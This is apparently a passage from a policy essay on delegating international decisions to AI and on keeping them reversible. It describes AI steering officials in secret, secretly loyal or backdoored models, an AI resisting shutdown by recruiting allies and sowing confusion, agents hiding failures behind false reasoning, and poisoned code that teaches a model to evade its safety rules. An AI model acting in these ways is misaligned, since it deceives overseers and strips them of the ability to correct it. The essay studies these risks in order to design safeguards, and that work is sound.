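Governments could reverse any one of these transfers early on. After all five transfers, they would have to find money, train pilots, build sensors and agree on a target while the injections continued. A government that wanted to start reversing them would also have to persuade the others to accept the risk that the injections would stop suddenly.

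*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) emphasises that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people. They may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when no realistic way of restoring human influence remains. By this standard, losing the pilots matters more than handing over the yearly calculation, because the pilots are part of what people would need to regain influence.

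Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe how each loss of influence leads to another but leave out feedback in the other direction, such as protest, political movements and conflict between groups. People also react to what they expect AI to do, so a trend can reverse partway through. The public argument over handover in November 2026 fits this description, since people were objecting to a transfer that had not yet happened.

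Jedlička's objection is a reason to think a smooth, unnoticed decline is less likely. The objection is weaker once AI runs the police and the army. Kulveit and colleagues expect such a state to predict unrest and suppress it early. Opposition also doesn't guarantee a good result, and Jedlička himself expects that the social conflict AI provokes could be among its most serious effects.

### Human failure, better alignment and stable rights

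Critics of an AI-run authority argue that its goal may be wrong and that its mistakes could last, because no rival could correct it and it could operate without human cooperation. Supporters of such an authority have replies to some of these claims.

One reply is that human institutions also choose bad goals and entrench themselves. A committee of diplomats could easily set a harmful temperature target, and the five permanent members of the Security Council have kept their vetoes for eight decades. This is a fair answer to the claim about wrong goals, because an AI system has to be compared with the people who would otherwise decide, but it does not address the claim about human cooperation. The Soviet Union kept one party in power for about seventy years, but it still needed officials and soldiers, and a coup by hardliners in August 1991 failed partly because military units would not attack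 the Russian parliament.

Another reply is that alignment may improve. Højmark and colleagues studied versions of o3 without safety training, and researchers can now measure one kind of misalignment and try to reduce it. Christiano calls the existing fixes promising but partial. Better methods would answer the worry that a system might learn the wrong goal, but they would not help if people gave it the wrong goal. For example, a thermostat that worked perfectly would still have been set to 1.37°C.

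Success at alignment could make lock-in easier. The institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe lasts because its AI systems keep the goals they were given. A misaligned system might eventually abandon the founders' constitution, though probably not for anything better. As alignment improves, an AI is less likely to disobey its founders, so it matters more who they are.

The remaining reply is that permanence is not bad in itself, because a stable constitution can protect people's rights. Germany's constitution of 1949, for example, forbids any amendment that would affect the principle of human dignity, because its drafters had seen a dictatorship destroy the previous republic. An AI authority that could never permit slavery or genocide would have a strong advantage over one that a future majority could corrupt. But German judges still decide what dignity requires in new cases,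 and the constitution allows the German people to replace it.

The value of a permanent rule also depends on whether the people who wrote it were right. The US Constitution of 1787 prohibited any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. Because that protection had an end date, Congress was able to ban the trade from January 1, 1808.

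## Hidden management by AI behind human officials

Under hidden management, an AI system in effect makes an institution's decisions while the public believes that people make them. Governments would not get the chance to object, whereas any government in the geoengineering example could have objected because it could see each decision pass to AI.

This definition requires both that an AI system makes the decisions and that this is hidden. It therefore excludes an official who uses AI to tidy the wording of a decision she has already made. It also excludes an authority whose treaty openly gives an AI system the final word, though that arrangement may be unwise.

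### Four cases

Suppose the ceasefire authority's AI system only recommends findings, and the six officials vote on them. The table shows four ways the officials might not really be in charge, or might hide how much they rely on AI.

| Case | What happens | Who is deceived | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber-stamping | Officials approve whatever the system proposes | The public and both governments, and perhaps the officials, who may think they are using their own judgement | Deliberately false proposals that nobody catches |
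| Undisclosed drafting | Officials sign reports and legal advice that AI wrote | Readers, including colleagues who rely on the advice | Drafting records, or signs of AI writing in the text |
| Secret loyalty | Somebody has trained the system to favour country B, or a company | Everyone except the people behind the loyalty | Findings that change when the countries swap names, or suspicious training records |
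| Steering | The system selects evidence and options that lead officials towards its own aims | Everyone, including the developer | Advice that keeps enlarging the system's role, or that independently built systems contradict |

Undisclosed drafting is the mildest case, and it becomes hidden management only if the draft determines the decision. Rubber-stamping can happen without a plot, but it makes secret loyalty and steering much more dangerous because nobody checks the advice.

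A high approval rate is poor evidence of rubber-stamping. If the system is right 97 percent of the time, careful officials will approve about 97 percent of its proposals. A better test is to plant false proposals and see whether officials catch them. If careful officials have a 50 percent chance of catching each one, they would miss ten in a row only about one time in a thousand.

Steering is the hardest case to detect. Investigators looking for a secret loyalty can list the countries and companies that might benefit and test whether the system favors any of them. A system with aims of its own might treat them all alike and pass every test.

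### Asimov's Machines and Clarke's Overlords

In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), set in 2052, four computers called the Machines plan the world economy. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, worries about small failures that should not have happened. A steel company has produced too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and output has fallen at a mercury mine in Spain. He learns that several of the people responsible belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He suspects them of ignoring the Machines' instructions and plans to outlaw the group.

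Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, disagrees with Byerley. The Machines expect some executives to disobey, so they adjust their instructions to allow for it. They arranged the failures themselves, so that their opponents would lose important jobs and move to posts where they could do no harm. Calvin thinks the Machines are protecting themselves because humanity would suffer without them, and keeping quiet because the truth would make people unhappy. Byerley calls this horrible. Calvin suggests that it may be wonderful, since it ends serious conflict.

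In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953), alien ships arrive over the world's main cities. The aliens, whom people call the Overlords, take charge of international affairs to keep humanity from destroying itself. Their leader, Karellen, works through the UN Secretary-General, Rikki Stormgren, and refuses to let any human see him. Wars end and people prosper, although they do less creative work.

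The Overlords rule openly but hide their purpose. They serve a vast cosmic mind and have come to watch over human children as the children merge into it. The parents are the last ordinary generation, and humanity dies out. Even if Stormgren had truthfully told the public who gave him his instructions, people would not have known what they were accepting.

### If the results are good

In an appendix to *Perpetual Peace*, Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could succeed only in secret, because announcing it would make everyone resist. Asimov's Machines fail this test. If they had announced that they would ruin the career of anyone who opposed them, they would have gained many more opponents.

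The test still allows some secrecy. An agency can announce that it makes surprise inspections without saying when they will happen, and the ceasefire authority can tell its officials that some proposals will be false. Kant also saw that passing the test does not make a policy just, because a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide an unjust one. The Overlords could announce their rule because nobody was able to resist it.

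A second problem is consent. Countries A and B agreed to be judged by six officials, not by an AI system, even one that judges better. Similarly, in *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a surgeon commits battery by operating on a patient who had agreed to a different surgeon, even if the operation does no harm.

Hidden management also makes the causes of mistakes harder to find. Suppose an update to the ceasefire system raises its share of wrong findings from 3 to 10 percent. People who believe that officials make the findings will probably replace the officials instead of examining the update, and the share will stay at 10 percent.

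This problem is more serious in Asimov's story, because Calvin can explain any failure as a deliberate correction. Byerley would see the same falling output at a mine whether the Machine was protecting humanity or had broken down. When he objects that she is guessing, she replies that her guess rests on a lifetime's experience with robots, but he has no way to check the guess.

A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, can reply that people sometimes reject what would save them. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that it may occasionally be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. The philosopher Bernard Williams later called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it suits an elite that hides its principles from the people it rules.

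Secrecy has sometimes helped to keep the peace. In October 1962 President Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by promising privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. Making the promise public might have wrecked the deal. But voters had chosen Kennedy to make such decisions, and historians could later use witnesses and records to judge what he did.

A consequentialist also has to count the damage if the secret comes out. If the chance of exposure is 5 percent each year, the chance within twenty years is 64 percent. After exposure, Country A might reject every past finding against it, including the correct ones, and go back to war. A system that was very good at hiding would reduce this risk but make it harder for others to know whether the results were good. The consequentialist case is therefore strongest for a secret that is kept briefly and shared by some accountable people,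 and weak for permanent management that nobody can inspect.

### How readily people follow a machine

Rubber-stamping is an extreme form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people overlook problems that a system fails to flag and act on its wrong advice. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

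*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong.

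On the easier problems, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the public switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 9 percent of all trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent, including trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the public followed its advice about 18 percent of the time and the cadets about 8 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but so might greater familiarity with AI, because the cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022.

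Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include cases where people had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

Most participants therefore resisted wrong advice, but they had not worked with the same system for years. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more of these mistakes with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Officials who have seen a system get hundreds of findings right may have largely stopped checking them by the time it makes a serious mistake. The experiment also did not test whether people notice what a system leaves out, such as a video missing from a summary.

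Ignoring a machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under stress, rejected the identification. An authority that trained its officials only to distrust AI could make such mistakes more likely.

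### AI-written text at the UN and in governments

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, looked for signs of AI in 15,919 press releases from UN country teams. They estimated that AI had written or substantially changed 3.1 percent of the text in early 2023, 10.1 percent by the third quarter of that year and 13.7 percent a year later. The share was about 20 percent for teams in Latin America and the Caribbean. Growth had slowed by 2024, but Liang and colleagues caution that newer models may be harder to detect.

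In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on older texts from the British and Swedish parliaments and on AI-written versions of them, then applied it to newer texts.

| Texts that the classifier flagged as AI-written | Britain, 2021 | Britain, 2026 | Sweden, 2021–22 | Sweden, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
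| The text as a whole | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| At least one paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% | 1.0% | 9.4% |

The earliest figures are almost certainly false alarms, because few politicians could have used AI writing tools before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Suvanto and colleagues searched all the texts for mentions of AI help and found none. Guidelines from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a global association of parliaments, recommend labelling AI-assisted documents but are not binding.

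Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, checked about 3,000 documents from ten American and Chinese official sources for AI writing. They found statistically significant signs of it in four of the sources by 2026. China's internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules for AI, scored highest. They found no sign of AI writing in news from the White House science office or in AI-related documents in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. The company that makes their detector helped fund the study, and the detector's accuracy in Chinese has had little independent testing.

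These studies show that undisclosed AI drafting is common enough to measure, but not that AI made any of the decisions. Detecting AI-written text does not reveal whether an official asked the AI for a policy or only for clearer sentences.

The more important influence may be on which options officials consider, and it may leave no trace in the text. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that when an official asks a chatbot for policy options, one of them has to come first. An official could rewrite every word of the answer and still choose from the system's list. If many offices use the same few models, a slight bias in one model affects every office that uses it. Officials may be less easily led, though, than the AI voters in Rehm's fishing experiment, who relied heavily on the summaries they were given.

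### Secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls a model secretly loyal if it advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users being told. The actor could be a state, a company or one executive. The model might act on this loyalty only in rare circumstances, or it might look for opportunities to do so in everything it does.

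In *AI Integrity*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, distinguishes the problem of a model pursuing someone else's agenda across many situations from two simpler ones. One is systematic political bias, which ordinary tests can find fairly easily. The other is a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. IAPS judged that current models lacked the intelligence and awareness to pursue such an agenda, but might soon acquire them. The Hugging Face incident makes that judgement less reassuring.

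*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by Kwon and colleagues of their paper, describes small models that other researchers have already trained to favour a chosen actor under specific conditions. Auditors who could only question the models failed to tell them apart from normal ones. The Foundation for American Innovation describes another experiment, in which auditors uncovered a planted goal only when they had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. An international body that rents a model and can only question it would lack that access, which would make a planted goal harder to find.

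The nearest example of a secret loyalty in a widely used model was probably an accident. In July 2025 people noticed that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, which has to be deliberate, but users would have seen much the same behaviour from a model that had one.

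It also matters who tests an AI system for hidden loyalties. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that US government agencies have strong reason to search for a loyalty to a foreign state or an AI company, but much less reason to search for a loyalty to the president they work for. Similarly, if the country that supplied the ceasefire authority's system also tested it, that country would have much less reason to search for a loyalty to itself.

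*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, describes how far a secret loyalty might spread. The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to make the next generation of models loyal to him, and those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors. Eventually armies might deploy robots loyal to him too, and no other person would need to know. The paper assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and it focuses on coups within a single state.

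The argument applies more strongly to some international bodies than to others. A secretly loyal AI system in the ceasefire authority could bias its findings for years, but would have no troops to seize power with. The same system in a world peace force that relied on autonomous weapons might control the only army left.

### Confusion about who is acting

In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano described how an AI system that pursued its own aims might resist people who tried to stop it (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He said such a system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, he said, "it's going to be very unclear what is happening," and ordinary people might not know whether the problem was the AI, a government abusing AI or a technology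 company abusing it.

This is a forecast about more capable systems and no experiment supports it, but the ceasefire authority example shows why it is plausible. Suppose the authority's findings start to favour B. A would suspect that B had planted a secret loyalty in the AI. B might blame the developer, and the developer might blame careless officials. If the AI was steering all of them, it would benefit from the quarrel without having to start it, because governments that distrust each other would struggle to agree on switching it off.

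People can exploit the same confusion. A government that broke the ceasefire could claim that the AI invented the evidence. An official who took a bribe could say that he only followed the AI's recommendation. Evidence that hidden management is possible makes both excuses more believable, which is a reason to keep records of who proposed and who approved each finding.

### Evidence that would count against it

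Claims that AI secretly runs an institution can sound like old conspiracy theories about a secret world government. The most harmful of these is *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a Russian forgery that purports to record a Jewish plan to rule the world. In 1921 *The Times* of London showed that much of it was copied from an 1864 French satire that had nothing to do with Jews. Many believers were unmoved, and Hitler wrote in *Mein Kampf* that a newspaper's repeated claims of forgery were the best proof that the *Protocols* were genuine.

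Suspicion of hidden AI management is reasonable only if evidence can weaken it. If the ceasefire officials catch most of the planted errors, they are probably not rubber-stamping. If signs of AI writing in UN press releases fell back to their 2022 level, that would be evidence against undisclosed AI drafting, unless detectors had stopped working.

How much a clean audit should reassure people about a secret loyalty depends on how good the audit is. Suppose people think there is a 10 percent chance that the system is secretly loyal to B, and an audit would catch 60 percent of such loyalties and never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance falls to about 4 percent. If the audit would catch only 10 percent of them, the chance falls only to about 9 percent. People then have reason to stay nearly as worried as before, but a clean result never gives them reason to worry more.

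The common argument against conspiracy theories, that somebody would probably talk, applies less to hidden management by AI. A secret world government run by people would need thousands of them to keep quiet for decades, whereas in Forethought's scenario one executive gives orders to AI systems and nobody else knows. But those systems would still leave training data, weights and logs, which investigators could examine even without witnesses.

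Steering comes closest to being impossible to disprove, because a sufficiently capable system might pass every test people gave it. That is a good reason for caution about giving such systems power in future, but it is not evidence that one is in charge now. None of the research described here suggests that AI secretly runs the UN or any other international body. A competent hidden manager would probably not have let the UN hold ten straw polls without choosing a new Secretary-General. A believer could reply, as Calvin might, that the deadlock is deliberate, but then nothing the UN did could count against the theory.

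## Rules for what may be delegated and how it can be taken back

Legislatures have long handed decisions to bodies that know more than they do. The US Congress, for example, lets the Environmental Protection Agency set the limit for arsenic in drinking water. But an agency may drift from its purpose, such as when the industry it regulates wins it over. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that anyone who delegates decisions to AI faces the same problem, and looks for answers in administrative law, which governs what agencies may do. Caputo is mainly concerned with how people govern AI itself and calls the analysis preliminary, but the tests drawn from administrative law could also apply to an international body.

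### Tests from administrative law

Caputo draws four main conditions from American law:

- The legislature must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and not an open grant of power.
- On questions of great importance, the legislature must be extremely explicit that the agency may decide.
- The agency must consider all the evidence and give its true reasons, not plausible ones that its lawyers thought of afterwards.
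- The agency must publish its proposed rules and let the people they affect comment.

For the ceasefire authority, "keep the border peaceful" would be a poor principle, because almost any action could serve it. "Identify who fired each shell that lands within ten kilometres of the border" would be much better, because people could check whether the system had done it. Freezing a country's money is important enough that the treaty should authorise it explicitly and set a maximum.

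The rule about reasons lets judges supervise an agency that knows more than they do. In 1983 the US Supreme Court rejected a road-safety agency's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. The judges were not engineers, but they could see that the agency had never explained why it did not simply require airbags.

Caputo would let an AI system do the research behind a safety threshold, though an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the result. The system could also divide a limited budget for safety testing, with a person approving any huge shift in how it is divided. Caputo is stricter about critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, and suggests that people should design those rules or closely direct the AI that does.

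These tests are weaker in practice than their wording suggests. Since 1935, the U.S. Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law for lacking an intelligible principle.

### No legislature or court above the body

Congress can rewrite an agency's powers or cut its budget, and voters can replace Congress. An international body has only its founding treaty, which may be very hard to amend. If the treaty's principle turns out to be vague, the AI system will keep filling the gaps in its own way.

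Courts also provide little check on the UN. *A Primer on the Relationship between the Security Council and the International Court of Justice* (Wiheba, 2024) explains that the Court has interpreted the Council's resolutions but has no formal power to review them. The Council can ask the Court for advice on any legal question, but has done so only once in more than seventy years. National courts seldom hold the UN accountable either. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people. American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because the UN has legal immunity.

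Public comment is also harder for a world body, because its public speaks thousands of languages, and governments and large companies would send the most polished replies. An AI system could summarise millions of comments, but it would then control what officials heard about its own proposals. The founders would therefore have to write the missing checks into the treaty.

### Decisions that only people may make

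The simplest check is to reserve some decisions for people. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, propose a "non-delegable core" of decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible consequences or moral judgements that nobody can fully specify in advance. They argue that somebody must answer for such decisions and be open to punishment or removal, however well AI might make them. Having one AI system review another does not help, because there is still no responsible person.

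In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government gradually removed human review from automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

An international body should at least reserve for people any decision to use force or to change the AI system's mandate. A strike is irreversible, and a system that could widen its own mandate could remove every other limit. People will take longer to decide, and will sometimes decide worse than the system would have. The safeguard is also weak if officials approve a strike after the system has chosen the target and written the only summary they read.

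Engin and colleagues concede that AI can be more consistent than a human bureaucracy and easier to inspect, but argue that this improves decisions without making anyone accountable for them. Their argument is convincing for the use of force but less so for famine relief, where a hungry family cares more about whether food arrives than about who is accountable for sending it.

### Reasons, appeals and disclosure

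Publishing an AI's reasons for a decision lets outsiders look for mistakes, but it can also help a country cheat, for example by revealing where the sensors are. The larger problem is that the reasons may be false. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which AI agents gave reasoning that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures.

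The legal reasons an AI system gives need particular care. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models and found that only about half of the legal rules they cited were correct, while the rest were the wrong rule or did not exist. The models answered without reference texts, so an authority could get better results by giving its system the treaty and past rulings. It should also require every reason to cite a recording or an article that a person can look up.

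An appeal to human judges gives someone outside the system the power to overturn its decisions. The UN's closest equivalent is the ombudsperson for its al-Qaeda and Islamic State sanctions list. By September 2024 the sanctions committee had decided 102 requests through this process and granted 71, according to Malanjum (2024), in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*. People with weak cases may not apply, but the figure still suggests review is worth having.

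It is also slow. Yassine Chekkouri's request, for example, took fourteen months. Malanjum, who held the post, complained that the office lacked full autonomy and that the UN's cash shortage was disrupting interviews with applicants. A court for an AI-assisted body would need its own funds and a deadline by which judges must confirm a penalty or it lapses. Guilty governments would then try to delay the ruling past the deadline, and a body with its own army could ignore the court.

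A disclosure rule would require each decision to carry a record of what the AI system proposed and what officials changed. Keeping the record takes time, and attackers could learn from it which system to target. Officials may also hide their use of AI, or label every decision as AI-assisted, which makes the label useless. The EU's AI Act requires a label on some AI-written text about matters of public interest, but exempts text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for. An official who approves every proposal could claim that exemption, so the record should include how often officials changed proposals and how long they spent reviewing each one.

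### Audits, expiry dates and trained staff

Independent auditors can look for hidden faults and secret loyalties before a system gets any authority, and again after each update. They can also question the plans for overseeing it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers found that Google DeepMind's argument for the safety of its models relied on human oversight that it did not adequately specify.

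Good audits require the model's weights and training data, which companies and governments guard closely. The methods are also immature. IAPS describes four ways to protect a model's integrity (securing the computers, checking the training data, examining the model and monitoring it in use) and calls them all significantly underdeveloped. If countries A and B each appointed their own auditors, each team would have a strong reason to search the model for loyalty to the other country.

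Expiry dates are less risky for a delegation to an AI system than they were for the expert panel on North Korea, because the decision can return to human officials if nobody renews the delegation. A veto on renewal would end the AI system's role, but ceasefire monitoring would continue. However, if officials can no longer do the work, governments will renew the delegation whatever they think of it.

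The body therefore needs enough trained people to run it without the system. Their practice will be an obvious target for budget cuts, because a machine does the same work more cheaply. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s because satellites had replaced it, then brought the subject back in 2015, partly out of concern about cyberattacks.

Keeping staff is not enough if their skills fade. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer": people who approve one request after another stop paying attention, and those who no longer do a task forget how. They recommend rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them ways to preserve their skills. Other research offers more specific remedies:

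- Officials rely less on AI if they must decide before seeing its recommendation, though people prefer systems that do not make them do this, according to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026).
- Training should include cases in which the system is known to be wrong, and overruling it should not harm anyone's career, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

The body should also limit the system's output to what people can check. If twenty officials each need half an hour per finding, they can review 320 in an eight-hour day. If the system issues 2,000 that day, most will get no real review. Officials could decide a tenth of all cases without AI help, which would keep them in practice and show whether the system is more accurate than they are.

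### Using several AI systems

A body might use three AI systems and adopt whichever finding at least two of them support. If each is wrong 5 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7 percent. Now suppose that a fifth of each system's errors are shared, so that in 1 percent of cases something misleads all three at once. The majority is then wrong about 1.5 percent of the time.

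| Share of each system's errors that all three make together | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| A fifth | 1.5% |
| Half | 2.7% |
| All | 5% |

Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one multiple-choice test. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies built them. A body that chose the three best models might therefore find their errors less independent than it expected.

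One likely reason is that developers train their models on much of the same public internet. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests that this shared data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs explain the correlations. Copies of one model are even less independent. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

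An attacker who sabotages one data source could also compromise the AI systems of every developer that trains on it. IAPS describes a security researcher who planted text in public code repositories and so taught DeepSeek's R1 model a way around its own safety rules.

In the test on Colombian law, a majority vote of all fifteen models answered 84.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. The test put voting at a disadvantage because each weak model's vote counted as much as a strong model's.

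Voting helped in an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They had AI agents write 48 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran each on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, though it would have fallen below one if failures were independent.

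Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the written specification. Treaty drafters could therefore prevent some shared failures by defining terms such as "attack" more carefully.

Disagreement between systems can also show officials which cases to examine themselves. In the example where a fifth of the errors are shared, the three systems disagree in about 12 percent of cases. Even if officials got all of those right, about 1 percent of findings would still be wrong, because all three systems had made the same mistake. To catch these, officials would also need to check some unanimous findings, preferably with different evidence, such as a visit to the crater.

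Safeguards can fail together. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers an AI authority far more capable than people, with a narrow mandate, a human override and regular renewal. Legislators can hold a central bank to account even if it explains its decisions badly, because they can see the inflation rate for themselves. But published reasons, questioning and sanctions would all weaken at once if nobody could judge an AI authority's work. This is a good reason to use the least capable system that can do each job.

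### A body founded after a nuclear war

Suppose a nuclear war has killed hundreds of millions of people, and soot from burning cities has dimmed the sun and ruined harvests. Sixty governments set up a recovery agency with two mandates, one to supervise the ceasefire and one to manage shared food stocks and climate measures. The governments elect a nine-member council, which needs six votes to act and has no vetoes. A separate court has its own judges and funds.

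A reasonable rule is that AI may act first only if a late decision would do more harm than a wrong one and people could correct the mistake. The table applies this rule to each task.

| Task | What AI may do | Who decides or can reverse it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the ceasefire line | Report explosions to both sides at once, without blaming anyone | Duty officer can correct a report | One hour |
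| Finding who broke the ceasefire | Recommend a finding, after officials have recorded their own view | Council decides; court can overturn it | Seven days to decide, thirty for an appeal |
| Freezing a country's money | Prepare the case | Council decides; court can lift the freeze | Lapses after thirty days unless the court confirms it |
| Using force | Supply evidence, with no control of weapons | Council decides and can order a halt | Approval lapses after fourteen days |
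| Forecasting harvests | Publish forecasts and the data behind them | Agency scientists can correct them | Before each monthly food allocation |
| Sending emergency food | Send up to ten days' supply at once | Duty officer can redirect it | Until the ship unloads |
| Setting regular rations | Recommend each country's share | Council decides; court can correct it | Seven days, with any shortfall made up in the next shipment |
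| Limiting pollution or altering sunlight | Model the options | Two-thirds of member governments decide | Yearly review, with a plan for stopping gradually |
| Changing the agency's mandate | Nothing | Member governments, by ratification | Mandate expires after ten years unless they renew it |

The agency should not freeze money automatically, because false alarms could be as common as on the border between A and B. A week's delay in freezing money seldom kills anyone, so speed matters less than it does for food, where the same delay may kill.

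The treaty should keep food rationing and peacekeeping apart, with separate AI systems and separate staff. Otherwise the agency could cut a country's rations to punish it for shelling. An AI system rewarded for reducing violations might even learn to cut rations if hungry armies fight less. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. The agency should adopt both rules if its peacekeepers use autonomous weapons.

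In its first months, the agency might have too few trained officials to meet these time limits. It could then rely on AI for more of the analysis, but it should take on fewer tasks rather than let AI make the reserved decisions.

### Emergencies

People can die while waiting for human review. Suppose a storm wrecks a port, and each day without food kills 500 people. A two-day review would lead to 1,000 deaths. If the system sends food to the wrong place 3 percent of the time, and each such mistake kills 5,000 people, letting it act at once would lead to 150 deaths on average. Review would be worse even if it caught every mistake. This is why AI may send emergency food under the rules in the table.

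The argument does not apply to the use of force. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches. An automatic response could have started a nuclear war.

Some emergencies will not fit the table, and the council may need to let AI do more for a while. Supporters of such powers argue that they need not become permanent, because they can lapse unless people renew them. Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority, and later ones need 60 percent. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed a threshold that eventually rises to 80 percent. The agency could require six of nine votes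 for the first fourteen-day extension, seven for the next and eight after that.

Renewal can still become routine. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. Rost gives the older example of Roman dictators, whose emergency powers were limited to six months. Cincinnatus gave them up after sixteen days in 458 BC, but in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

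The council might also depend on the AI system for evidence that the emergency continues, so before each vote it should hear from officials who have visited the affected places. By then, the staff should also have run the food shipments without the system for at least a day, so that the council knows it can refuse to renew.
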